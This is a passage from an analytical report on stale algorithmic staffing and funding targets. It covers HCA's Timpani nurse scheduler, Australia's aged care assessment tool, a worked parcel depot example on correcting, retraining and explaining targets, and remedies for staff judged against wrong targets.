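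Workers may also depart from an instruction because it is awkward to follow. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied packers in Alibaba's warehouses. They departed from the program's instructions for 5.8% of packages, sometimes because they had a better solution and sometimes because the prescribed arrangement was too awkward. The researchers wrote a new program that predicted when a packer would switch to a larger box and changed the instruction in advance. In a randomised experiment, the new program reduced switching from 29.5% to 23.8% of the packages it targeted and cut packing time for those packages by 4.5%.

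These four studies concern goods, so they are only indirect evidence about staffing. A ward manager has a personal incentive to add a nurse because it makes the manager's day easier, whereas a merchant gets no such benefit from ordering an extra brake pad. A manager whose bonus depends on the wage bill has the opposite incentive. An employer can measure the value of its own overrides by applying a random half of the proposed changes for a few weeks and comparing the results. It should exempt any override requested for safety, which may be most of them on a hospital ward.

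### Timpani at HCA

HCA says its nurse scheduling program, Timpani, is now in more than 130 hospitals, El Financiero reports. HCA developed it with Palantir, a data analytics company. HCA says Palantir supplied a software platform and engineers, while HCA's own clinical and nursing leaders led the design. Timpani plans staffing 30 days ahead, using staff preferences and forecasts of patient demand.

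Becker's Hospital Review reported that Ben Spears, a director at HCA, told a Palantir event in 2023 that making a schedule used to take 10 to 20 hours a month and now took one hour, and that a manager reviewed the result. HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) says the program has saved nursing leaders hundreds of hours. It also quotes a nurse coordinator who finds schedules easier to adjust, and describes a director who assured her team that she would check schedules for accuracy.

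Saving time limits how thorough the review can be. A manager with 40 nurses who each work 12 shifts a month has 480 assignments to check, which allows 7.5 seconds for each if she spends an hour on them. She would probably notice a night with nobody on duty, but she would be much less likely to notice that every night is one nurse short because the forecast is too low.

The second claim is about preferences. In 2025 HCA said it met 98% of nurses' requests for days off, and in its reply to El Financiero it said nurses get 98% of their shift preferences. These are different measures, since a nurse can get every day off she asks for and still work nights she would rather avoid. At 98%, a nurse who makes four requests a month would have about one refused each year. Among 50,000 such nurses that is roughly 48,000 refusals a year, so the company's average can be right while many nurses have a genuine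 complaint. The figure also doesn't measure whether a shift had enough nurses.

The AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, published a much more critical report in November 2026. Its researchers held eight focus groups between April and June with 16 registered nurses from six states, and a workshop in September with about 60 nurses. According to El Financiero, nurses said that Timpani had made them work six days in a row and ignored requests for days off. In one case, they said, it left an intensive care shift severely short of staff.

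A nurse and HCA disagree about whether hospital staff can override schedules. The nurse, who works in psychiatric care in Missouri and whom the report calls Luke, said nobody at his hospital could change a published schedule. He said a team in Nashville controlled it and staff could reach that team only through the app. HCA replied that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patient care requires it. Both statements could be accurate if leaders at Luke's hospital formally have the power but rarely use it, or if he doesn't know they have it. A count of overrides at each hospital would show how often leaders use the power.

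National Nurses United surveyed 256 nurses who use Timpani. They reported that it made shifts more likely to be understaffed or to have the wrong mix of skills for the patients, according to WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026). On 2 December 2026 the union protested in Tampa, where Palantir has an office. Palantir did not comment on the protest but had earlier called the union's claims baseless. It said its software helps hospitals run better, gets patients into beds sooner and prevents deaths.

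Amanda Hollingshead, an emergency nurse in Sarasota who joined the protest, gave the most specific account. She told WUSF that her department now starts the day with fewer staff and that the program creates partial shifts for agency nurses at times when extra help isn't needed, "leaving us with holes when we hit our busy times during the day". She also said patients wait longer for laboratory tests and medication.

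An hourly chart could test her account. Suppose an emergency department needs six nurses in the morning and ten in the evening, and the program schedules eight for both. The daily total is right, but the evening is two nurses short. This pattern could come from an old record of arrival times, a cost weight that favours cheap shifts, or agency nurses who accept only the hours that suit them. Her account fits all three causes, and each needs a different repair.

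Nothing published so far shows that stale data caused the problems at HCA. Scheduling staff for six working days in a row suggests that the optimiser's limit on consecutive days is missing or weak, and better forecasts would not correct that.

The samples are also small, and the union helped recruit them. Everyone in AI Now's focus groups and workshop belonged to National Nurses United, which has campaigned against hospitals' use of AI. HCA objected that the comments of 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable measure of the tool's effect. The researchers acknowledge that they can't determine how common the nurses' experiences are. According to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app*, the union represents more than 10,000 nurses at 20 HCA facilities, and 18 of those facilities were beginning contract talks at the time of the protest. The 256 survey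 responses are equivalent to less than 3% of those nurses. Both sides also have a reason to argue their case strongly during negotiations.

Still, HCA's evidence is no more independent than the union's. Katie Wells, a co-author of the AI Now report, defends the use of interviews by saying that independent research on these tools is scarce. The interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong and where to look, but not of how often it happens.

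HCA could supply the missing figures without a new experiment, because it introduced Timpani in stages, at nine sites in 2023 and more than 130 by late 2026. For each month, it could compare hospitals that already used Timpani with those that did not, looking at how many shifts had fewer nurses than planned and how long patients waited. If short-staffed shifts increased at each group of hospitals soon after it started using Timpani, the program would be a likely cause. If they increased everywhere at once, a general shortage of nurses or a budget cut would be more likely.

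### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

In Australia, assessors who disagreed with a result from the Integrated Assessment Tool had no power to replace it. The tool determines how much home care the government funds for an older person under the Support at Home program. An assessor interviews the person and enters answers about mobility, memory, daily life and wider circumstances. Davy explains in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that the tool converts these answers into scores and applies rules that sort the person into one of eight funding levels. The health department stresses that these are fixed rules and not artificial intelligence.

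The levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A result one level too low costs the person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year in care, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority for receiving the money.

HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors had been told they could apply clinical judgement to the results, but lost this power without an announcement when the program began in November 2025. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include a high-importance email of 14 October 2025 with the subject "Dot points on override", so officials were still preparing their position on overrides a few weeks before the launch. Lynda Henderson, who helped to design the tool, said she felt "fury" at its use as a prescriptive algorithm.

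The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions, even if they judged a result clinically inappropriate. He recommended changing the law so that the officials who make assessment decisions could substitute their own.

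The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that the department had used to revise the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Aged Care Guide reports that, according to evidence at a Senate hearing, the department never trialled the algorithm before its launch.

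The two accounts are compatible, because a trial of the questions can show that assessors understand the form without showing that the rules for turning answers into a funding level give people enough care. To test the rules, the department would have to follow people after their assessment and compare their funding level with the care they turned out to need. Open Forum's article found no public evidence that anyone had done this, and says the designers instead relied on experts' estimates of how much support each set of answers implied.

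The Ombudsman also found that public information did not adequately explain how answers produce a result, and called the tool a "technological black box". The royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts, had made one recommendation for plain explanations, a route to review and publication of the rules, and another for a body to audit automated decisions. The Ombudsman considered that the department had complied with neither. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. Experts could test this by running a few hundred anonymous assessments through the published rules and comparing the funding levels with those the tool had assigned.

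### How often the tool is wrong

The Ombudsman described many of the results as inappropriate, Orange City Life reports. That was his assessment of the cases and concerns before him. He did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how many were wrong.

Requests for review offer the nearest thing to a count. Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 of them.

| Outcome of the request | Number | Share |
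|---|---|---|
| Original decision confirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Of the 224 requests that ended in a decision to confirm or change the result, 59% led to a change. As in Idaho, where the share was similar, the people who reached a review were not a random sample, so the share of wrong results among all assessments is probably much lower. But some people with a strong case will have withdrawn or never applied, because they were ill or didn't know how the tool had produced its result.

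A changed result may also come from a mistake in the interview. Two former assessors described poor training and unrealistic workloads in *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned* (Egan, 2026). *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* (UA.News) reports that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. Assessors were also under considerable pressure, with about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

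If an assessor on the phone fails to learn that a client can't manage the stairs, even perfect rules will give the wrong level. Each review should therefore record whether the reviewer corrected an answer or disagreed with the level that correct answers produced. Only a disagreement of this kind is evidence against the rules. No published finding attributes the errors to stale data, and the lack of a test against people's actual needs is a better-supported criticism.

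Complaints could have helped separate these causes, but according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department made too little use of them in detecting faults. In one complaint, a family said that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. One case proves little about the algorithm, but if the department grouped complaints by diagnosis and found that many came from families of people with similar diseases, it would have good reason to examine how the rules treat those conditions.

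### The case for consistency

The government has a serious argument for keeping discretion out of the decision. If one assessor would put a client at level 5 and another at level 7, thousands of dollars depend on who visits. The department says aged care funding is limited and a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. Davy reports that Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, has said the previous system allocated A$4 billion incorrectly. The car parts experiment also shows that human discretion can make average results worse.

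If the budget is fixed, an override that raises one person's level of help may also make someone else wait longer. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Concern about delaying others is weaker while money goes unspent, and a member of parliament pointed to an underspend of A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. Rae attributed the underspend to care providers expanding more slowly than the government expected.

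Consistently applied rules that undervalue dementia will undervalue it for every client, whereas the errors of individual assessors partly cancel out. To show that the new system is better, the government would need to measure its errors by the same method that produced the A$4 billion figure for the old one. It could allow overrides and still control favouritism by auditing assessment organisations whose override rates are far above those of others with similar clients.

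Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that in mid-2026 Rae promised human oversight of contested results, while an opposition bill to restore the override passed the Senate against Labor's votes. Under the process announced in July, assessors can refer a result they consider wrong to the department. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, welcomed the plan because an official called the System Governor would have the final say. The Ombudsman doubted that this was enough, and in an interim report a Senate committee later called for an override at the point of assessment.

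The government now expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also promised an independent review of both algorithms, with a report due in the first half of that year.

Referrals will log only the worst disagreements, which is the same flaw as in the 14 shifts the depot supervisor raised. Before seeing the tool's result, assessors could instead write down the level they would choose, even while the law prevents them from applying their own choice. Suppose in 1,000 assessments they agree with the tool 800 times, would go higher 170 times and lower 30 times. Other clinicians could then assess a random sample from each of the three groups without seeing either answer. If the clinicians sided mostly with the assessors, the department would have evidence that the rules set funding too low and could see for which clients. If they sided mostly with the tool,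 the government would have much better support for its case than it has now.

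## Correcting, suspending or withdrawing a target

When a chart signals a problem, or overrides keep going in the same direction, somebody has to decide what target staff will work to on the next shift, often weeks before anyone knows the cause. An employer can prepare by listing its possible responses in advance, starting with the least disruptive. The list below is for the imaginary parcel depot, and its thresholds are invented.

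| Response | Condition written down in advance | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Add one worker per shift | The CUSUM signals a rise, or 8 of the last 20 shifts ran short | Shift supervisor, the same day |
| Re-estimate the level | The average error exceeds one worker over ten shifts, and the weekday pattern looks unchanged | Planning analyst, with the depot manager's approval |
| Retrain the model | Errors still differ by weekday, shift or type of parcel after the level is corrected | Head of planning |
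| Use a simple rule or the supervisor's judgement | Over 20 shifts the model does worse than the average of the last four same weekdays, or an input has failed | Depot manager, without needing the vendor's consent |
| Withdraw the target | Staff miss breaks on three shifts in a week, or the expiry date passes without a review | Any supervisor for the current shift; the director responsible for safety for longer |

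One extra worker brings most of the benefit of a full correction. If an alarm correctly indicates that demand has risen by 10%, going from 22 to 23 workers saves about 152 per shift, out of the 173 that the correct target of 24 would save. If the alarm is false, the extra worker costs 69 per shift. Adding one worker therefore saves money on average if the alarm has at least a 31% chance of being right. A second extra worker saves only another 22 if the alarm is right and costs another 119 if it is wrong, so the depot should wait for better evidence before adding a second.

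Re-estimating the level changes only the forecast's average, while retraining refits the whole relation between inputs and demand. Both need a count of all the work that arrived, not just the work completed. A learned policy may have no separate level to correct, so its owner may have to retrain it or switch to a simple rule.

Falling back on supervisors' judgement works only if they can still make a roster by hand in the time available. The depot should practise this once or twice a year.

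If the depot withdraws a staffing number, somebody still has to decide how many people come in, so the written plan must name a replacement. A target for individual pace can lapse without one. An employer can also keep such a number for planning but stop using it to judge people. The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths agreed to something like this after a strike in its warehouses in 2024. According to The New Daily's *Why Woolworths workers can't sleep at night* (2024), workers said they risked discipline if they picked goods at less than 100% of a standard rate, which the company had not previously enforced. OHS Reps' *WORKERS ON STRIKE OVER SAFETY CONCERNS* reports that union members filed more than 2,200 individual disputes.

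The strike ended after 17 days, according to Information Age. The World Socialist Web Site (2024), which opposed the deal, reported that the company kept its productivity framework. It also quoted the union's account of a new clause, under which the company would not discipline workers for their speed and acknowledged that not everybody can reach 100%. The dispute was about what the company could fairly demand, and nothing published shows that the standard times were out of date.

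Whoever is named in the plan needs the power to act without first proving the cause, and needs a deputy to cover nights and weekends. Suspending a target should be easier than reinstating it, since going without a target for a few days usually does less harm than using a wrong one for a few more weeks. Reinstatement should require a written explanation of what was wrong and a test on recent shifts.

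### How much old data to keep

Suppose the depot has counted all demand on four shifts since the change and wants to estimate the new average. It could use those four shifts alone or add twelve older ones. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, is

mean squared error = s² ÷ (n + m) + (m × d ÷ (n + m))²

where n is the number of new shifts, m the number of old ones, s the standard deviation of demand (2 workers) and d the distance that average demand has moved. The first term is random variation, which shrinks with more data. The second is the error from treating old demand as if it were current.

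| Records used | Demand moved by 0.5 workers | Demand moved by 2 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 new shifts | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 new and 12 old shifts | 0.39 | 2.5 |

When demand has drifted only slightly, including the older shifts cuts the error by more than half. When demand has moved by two workers, the older shifts pull the estimate 1.5 workers back towards the old level, which far outweighs the benefit of the extra data. A long history is therefore better only when demand has moved little, which in this case means by less than about 1.15 workers.

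The depot doesn't know how far demand has moved, and four shifts are too few to measure it well. The difference between the old and new averages has a standard error of 1.15 workers, equal to the move at which the old data stops helping. Knowing the cause is often a better guide. If a large customer has just signed a contract, the depot should drop the old level at once. If nobody can name a cause and the error has grown slowly, it can keep more history. After an apparent rise, it should give the newer shifts more weight, because an estimate that is too low is worse than one that is too high by the same amount.

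The depot can also use different records for different parts of the forecast. Four shifts provide almost no information about the weekday pattern or the spread of demand, so the depot can take those from the older records and only the level from the new ones. It can use the CUSUM to decide which shifts count as new, since the change probably began just after the running total was last at zero.

### When retraining is worth its cost

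Retraining should be compared with the next cheapest correction, not with doing nothing. Suppose retraining, testing and approval cost the depot 8,000. A corrected forecast saves 173 per shift compared with leaving the target at 22, so retraining would recover its cost in 47 shifts. But an analyst could get the same saving in an afternoon by re-estimating the forecast's level. If retraining saves only another 30 per shift beyond that, by correcting the weekday pattern, it takes 267 shifts to recover its cost.

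Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the decision in this way, adding the cost of every retrain to the cost of errors over a planning period. They prove that retraining cannot pay if

T − √(α ÷ L) < 1

where T is the number of periods, α the cost of one retrain and L the most that a model trained one period later can save in a period. For a plan of twelve months, the rule excludes retraining only if it costs more than 121 times that monthly saving. It can rule out an extravagant retrain but rarely settles an ordinary case.

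Their method for ordinary cases forecasts how well the old model and a new one would perform, and retrains when a cautious estimate of the total cost is lower with retraining. It had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, all for tasks that sort cases into categories. Drift detectors did worse when retraining was expensive because they ignore its cost. On electricity prices, the best schedule in hindsight never retrained at the high cost and retrained 5.6 times on average at the low cost, while ADWIN, a common detector, triggered an average of one retrain in both cases.

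An alarm may also be a poor trigger for retraining if retrains are limited. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) reports 3,933 simulations in which a model could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times. The table gives accuracy on artificial data after the change, for models that stay frozen between retrains.

| When the model retrains | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
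| When the error rate passes a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN signals | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Most of the threshold policy's retrains were triggered by random variation before the change. With short delays, it retrained 11.7 times on average before a sudden change and never after it. Its accuracy rose by 22 percentage points when retraining took longer, because the wait blocked some of the false triggers. The threshold policy did best where conditions switched back and forth, but its advantage over the fixed schedule could be due to chance.

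Dasari used a simple linear model with immediately available outcomes, and inserted the changes artificially even in the real datasets. The cap on retrains also makes false alarms unusually harmful. Still, the result supports the depot's order of responses, which is to add a worker on the day of an alarm and retrain the model only if easier corrections fail. It also shows that a monthly schedule skips every second retrain if preparing a new model takes five weeks, because the old model stays in use until the new one is ready.

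The retraining policy made no practical difference when the model also learned from each new record. But at a depot that records only completed work, such a model would keep learning the cap on that work.

Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested routine retraining, without an alarm, for ten models on sales data covering more than 43,000 products and product-store combinations. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%. Less frequent retraining hardly changed the accuracy of the average forecast, but on daily data it made forecasts of high and low levels up to 5% or 6% worse. That loss of accuracy matters more here because a staffing target depends on such a level. Zanotti assumed stable demand, so the study gives no reason to delay a correction after a break in demand.

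### Hiring in stages as the forecast improves

An employer that is unsure of the new staffing level can set the roster over several days. Feng, Manshadi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dynamic Staffing with Predictions*, studied this for Amazon's delivery stations, where forecasts improve as the day being staffed approaches but fewer workers remain available. Each day the employer receives a forecast range for demand and decides how many more people to hire.

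In its simplest form, their rule is to hire as early as possible, but never to let the total exceed the bottom of the latest range by more than a fixed allowance. Suppose that two weeks ahead the depot expects to need between 18 and 28 workers. The day before, the range will be only four workers wide, but the depot can then hire at most five agency workers. At the depot's costs, the best allowance is four, so it first hires 18 + 4 = 22 people. If the later range is 21 to 25, it adds three, and if the range is 18 to 22, it adds none. The worst possible cost is 600, which occurs if four workers are idle or the depot is one worker short. If the depot had to fix the number two weeks ahead, it would hire 26, and the worst possible cost would be 1,200.

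Feng and colleagues prove that no other rule for deciding day by day has a lower worst-case cost. The proof assumes that the employer knows how many workers will remain available and how wide each range can be. It also assumes that the ranges contain the true demand or, apart from rare failures, miss it by no more than a known amount. In the basic version, the employer can't cancel a hire. In tests with artificial data over 14 days, the method cost 5.6% less on average than an approximation of the best policy based on estimated probabilities.

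A target that has just set off an alarm may well break the assumption about ranges. If the later range is 18 to 22 and demand is 26, the depot is four workers short and loses 2,400, four times the supposed maximum. The depot should therefore correct the ranges before relying on the guarantee. An extension allows the employer to cancel hires at a cost. That cost should include what workers lose through late cancellations like those at LanguageLine.

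### Running the old and new targets side by side

Before switching, the depot can test the corrected system on the past year's data with a series of cut-off dates, as Zanotti did. It can then run both systems on live data and save both targets before each shift. Meanwhile, staff should work to the old target with the extra worker, so that the comparison leaves nobody short-handed.

If the depot counts all arriving work, it can calculate what each target would have cost on every shift, regardless of which target it used. Ten shifts are enough to reveal the forecast error, but showing the financial saving takes longer. With average demand at 22, a target of 24 costs 300 more than a target of 22 on half of all shifts and saves up to 1,200 on the busiest, so it would take about 48 shifts to distinguish the average saving of 173 from chance. The depot should therefore base the decision to switch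 mainly on forecast errors and coverage, and set the pass thresholds for both before the comparison starts.

To learn how people respond to the new target, which a comparison on paper cannot show, the depot can use it on a random half of shifts for a few weeks and compare breaks, backlogs and complaints between the two halves. The depot should keep the old system ready in case the new one fails.

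The people who do the work should also see the old and new results before the new one affects them. The U.S. Postal Service pays rural mail carriers according to how long their routes are estimated to take, and in May 2023 it changed how it makes those estimates. Most of the old evaluations were more than five years old, Federal News Network reports, and about two-thirds of carriers faced a pay cut. The Postal Service had sampled data on 4,000 routes in a pilot and delayed the launch to review the data and set up a joint process with the union for resolving disputes.

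Even so, carriers reported basic errors. Jared Lankford, a carrier in Missouri, said the system counted a cluster of mailboxes as one and took 39 boxes off his route. He accepted that his mail volume had fallen but could not verify the figures. Edmund Carley, who leads an association of postmasters, argued that annual counts would have spread the reduction over ten years instead of imposing it "in one afternoon". An employer that has neglected its counts for that long could phase in cuts but apply increases immediately.

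### Staff judged against a wrong target

A corrected target applies from the next shift, but someone may already have lost a bonus or a job because of the wrong one. Suppose the depot's parcels became bulkier and each now takes 10% longer to handle. The fair standard falls from 100 parcels per shift to about 91. A worker who received a warning for handling 95 had exceeded the fair standard by more than 4%.

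The depot should recalculate ratings, warnings and bonuses from the date the parcels changed, rather than from the later date of the alarm. If the date of the change is uncertain, the depot should give staff the benefit of the doubt. To do this, the depot must have kept each version of the target and a record of every decision that relied on it.

The clearest documented example comes from public schools in Washington, D.C., although the cause was a calculation error, not stale data. A contractor, Mathematica, miscalculated the 2012–13 scores that measured teachers' effect on pupils' test results. The schools' head of personnel, Jason Kamras, blamed "a programming error", according to Education Next's *Quick Thoughts on the Screwed Up DC IMPACT Ratings*. Labor Notes' *D.C. Teacher Evaluation Errors Burn Teachers and Students* reports that the scores made up 35% of a teacher's evaluation and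 that a high evaluation could bring a bonus of up to $25,000.

*D.C. Schools Disclose Errors in Teacher Evaluations; Union Wants Answers* (Ujifusa, 2013) reports that an error gave 22 teachers ratings that were too low and another 22 ratings that were too high. The school system raised the low ratings, promised any bonuses that went with them, and let the other 22 teachers keep their ratings. It was also trying to reinstate a teacher who had lost a job because of the error. The 44 affected teachers were about 10% of those whose evaluations used test scores, though officials stressed that they were only 44 of 4,000 teachers overall.

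The school system also corrected a rule it had not clearly explained to staff, which gave classroom observations by administrators more weight than those by expert teachers. It recalculated the scores with equal weights wherever the original weighting had lowered them, according to HuffPost's *Minor Glitch Leads To Major Criticism Of Michelle Rhee's Signature Initiative*.

In a letter to the union that HuffPost published, Kamras wrote that teachers with overstated scores "will not be informed". Protecting their pay was fair, since they had done nothing wrong. But a teacher who doesn't know that a score was inflated may be puzzled by a lower one the next year, and people outside the school system cannot check whether it identified every affected teacher. The union asked for a list of all affected teachers and a full description of the error and how it was discovered. Without publishing names,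 an employer could tell each affected person privately and let an independent reviewer repeat the calculation.

The Postal Service has been less consistent. When it loaded new pay evaluations too early for 784 routes, it promised in a notice to carriers headed *IMPORTANT* to make up any underpayment and not to reclaim any overpayment. But the carriers' union, NRLCA (2024), complained that when the Postal Service later credited missing mailboxes to routes, it gave no back pay for the time the mailboxes had been missing. The World Socialist Web Site (2024), a partisan outlet, reported that carriers whose pay rose after an October evaluation would have to repay the increase.

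Back pay may also leave other losses uncovered. After a separate payroll error, the union's president told Federal News Network that people had got their money back but were still dealing with "spin-off issues". An employer should ask each person what other losses the error caused, such as a bank charge or a missed promotion.

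## What an explanation of a target can tell staff

A packer who gets a warning for handling 95 parcels can contest it only if she knows that the standard is 100 and when somebody last timed the work. A good explanation of the target would include both facts. Many software-generated explanations leave them out, and some stay the same even when the target becomes inaccurate.

### Secrecy, training and complexity

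The researcher Jenna Burrell argued in 2016 that algorithms are hard to understand for different reasons, which need different remedies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which builds on her work, lists her reasons as secrecy by a company or state, the reader's lack of technical training, and the complexity of machine learning.

Idaho's care budget formula needed only addition and subtraction, so the main obstacle to checking a budget was secrecy, which disclosure can remedy. Organisations often object that disclosure would give away trade secrets or help people to game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that these objections can also shield a decision-maker who has cut corners, so regulators should not accept them without scrutiny. They argue that an organisation can usually disclose the characteristics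 of its training data and the main design settings without doing either, even if nobody can follow the model's inner workings. They think disclosing error rates carries so little risk that a suspicious pattern in them should trigger further disclosure.

This argument is legal rather than experimental, but it applies to the depot. A competitor would gain almost nothing from learning that the depot's parcel records end in December. Workers could distort the labour standard by slowing down while an observer times them, but keeping the date of the last timing secret would not prevent that.

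Disclosing a program's source code alone does little for staff without technical training. A packer would need somebody to explain it in plain words, or a union representative who can pay an analyst to read it. If the model combines thousands of decision trees, the analyst may not be able to follow it either. The employer then has to use a simpler model or run a separate calculation that summarises what the complex one does. Most explanation software produces summaries of this kind.

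### What a worker might be given

The same depot target can be explained in several ways. The last column of the table shows what happens to each explanation if demand rises by 10% and nobody updates the program.

| Kind of explanation | Example | After demand rises |
|---|---|---|
| General account | The program forecasts parcels, divides by 100 per worker and adds a margin | Unchanged |
| Attribution | A customer's sale adds 2.5 workers | Unchanged |
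| Counterfactual | The target would be 24 if the program forecast at least 2,180 parcels | Unchanged, but staff can compare 2,180 with what arrives |
| Similar past shifts | Five earlier Thursdays with a sale needed 20 workers on average | Changes only if the list includes recent shifts |
| Dates and recent errors | The records end in December, and 3 of the last 20 shifts ran short | 10 of the last 20 shifts ran short |

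Unlike a general account, which is easy to write and applies to every shift, an attribution can show why Thursday has more people than Wednesday.

### An attribution for the target of 22

An attribution divides a model's output into contributions from each input. The best-known method uses a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing a joint profit among partners. A popular software package, SHAP, applies his rule to prediction models.

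Suppose the depot's program uses two facts about a shift, whether it falls on a Thursday and whether a large customer is holding a sale. It estimates from last year's records how many parcels to expect in each case. It then divides that number by the labour standard of 100 parcels per worker and adds the safety margin of 1.7 workers.

| Shift | Forecast parcels | Target before rounding |
|---|---|---|
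| Ordinary day, no sale | 1,600 | 17.7 |
| Thursday, no sale | 1,700 | 18.7 |
| Ordinary day, sale | 1,800 | 19.7 |
| Thursday, sale | 2,000 | 21.7 |

A Thursday with a sale therefore gets 22 workers, four more than an ordinary day. How much of that comes from the sale depends on the order of counting. If Thursday comes first, it adds 1 worker and the sale then adds 3. If the sale comes first, each adds 2. Shapley's rule takes the average over all possible orders:

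Thursday = ½ × [(18.7 − 17.7) + (21.7 − 19.7)] = 1.5

sale = ½ × [(19.7 − 17.7) + (21.7 − 18.7)] = 2.5

The starting value and the contributions add up to the target, since 17.7 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 21.7. Ten inputs can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so software has to take shortcuts or use a sample of the orders.

Now let true demand rise by 10% while the program keeps last year's figures.

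| | Before the rise | After the rise | After refitting to all demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, no sale | 17.7 | 17.7 | 19.3 |
| Contribution of Thursday | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.65 |
| Contribution of the sale | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.75 |
| Target before rounding | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.7 |
| Published target | 22 | 22 | 24 |
| Workers such a shift needs on average | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| Chance of running short | 16% | 50% | 16% |

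The attribution does not change, because it is still Thursday, the sale is still on and the program still does the same calculation. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes how the program reached 22, but the model is stale and 22 is the wrong number. Staff who read the explanation carefully would understand the program better but have no more reason to doubt the target than before.

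Even someone who saw the attributions before and after refitting might miss the problem, because 1.6 of the two missing workers are in the starting value and only 0.4 in the contributions. Displays that show only the most important contributions would hide most of the error.

The labour standard is even harder to find. It is 100 on every shift, so replacing this shift's value with an ordinary day's makes no difference, and Shapley's rule gives the standard a contribution of zero. Yet if parcels have become bulkier and a worker can now handle only 91, the target is two workers too low. This kind of attribution covers what varies between shifts but omits the assumptions that all shifts share, which are often the oldest.

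### When the forecast is right and the explanation is wrong

The reverse can also happen. In *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, Iyer (2026) generated five years of weekly sales for 18 invented stores, so that the true effect of every promotion was known. Forecasting models trained on these sales divided each forecast into a baseline and a "lift", the extra sales due to the promotion.

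The explanations were nearly right when merchants held promotions at random. But when merchants favoured weeks when demand was already high, the models counted sales that would have happened anyway as part of the promotion's effect. A neural network overstated the lift by 33% to 40%, and LightGBM, a widely used program that combines decision trees, overstated it by 26%. The network's forecasts for promotion weeks were still only about 6% too high in total.

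The network's explanations also passed the usual checks. They added up, stayed similar when Iyer retrained the network, moved in the right direction when prices fell, and agreed with both actual sales and LightGBM. These checks could not reveal the error because the bias was in the data that both models learned from. Using the stated lift to choose which half of the promotions to keep worked almost perfectly, but stock orders based on its size were off by 44% to 48% of the true lift.

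The data is artificial and the work has a single author, so the percentages may not carry over to a real workplace, but the mechanism probably will. If the depot's customer tends to hold sales in busy weeks, part of the 2.5 workers attributed to the sale is due to the season. Nobody would notice until the customer moved the sale to a quiet week and the program rostered too many people.

Iyer also tested 703 versions of the models on real retail data and found no relation between how many checks a version passed and how well it forecast. When a vendor says it has validated its explanations, the next question is therefore whether it compared them with the model or with measured effects.

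### Explanations that staff can check against the work

A counterfactual describes what would have had to be different for the target to change. At the depot, a forecast of 2,180 parcels would give 21.8 + 1.7 = 23.5, which the program rounds up to 24. After the rise, about 2,200 parcels arrive on a Thursday with a sale. A worker who sees the daily count can tell that there are enough parcels for a target of 24 and that the program has not accounted for them.

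How useful an explanation is depends on the condition it states. "The target would be 19 if there were no sale" is just as faithful, but nobody can use it to find the error. An employer should choose conditions that staff can observe, including at least one about the labour standard, such as "The target would also be 24 if the standard were 91 parcels per worker."

Similar past shifts can explain a target well if they are recent. Suppose the program lists five sale Thursdays from last year, which needed 18, 21, 20, 22 and 19 workers. Their average of 20 seems to confirm the forecast. The five latest such shifts needed 23, 20, 24, 22 and 21, an average of 22. But if the depot records only completed work, those same five shifts appear to have needed 22, 20, 22, 22 and 21, an average of 21.4. The list should therefore include dates and count the parcels left on the floor.

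The age of the data is mainly a reason to check further. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that when demand is stable, most models can go a full year without refitting and lose little accuracy. Staff who read only that the depot's records end in December can't tell whether this matters. They can tell if they also read that half of recent shifts ran short, when the depot plans for at most one in five.

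### When explanation methods disagree

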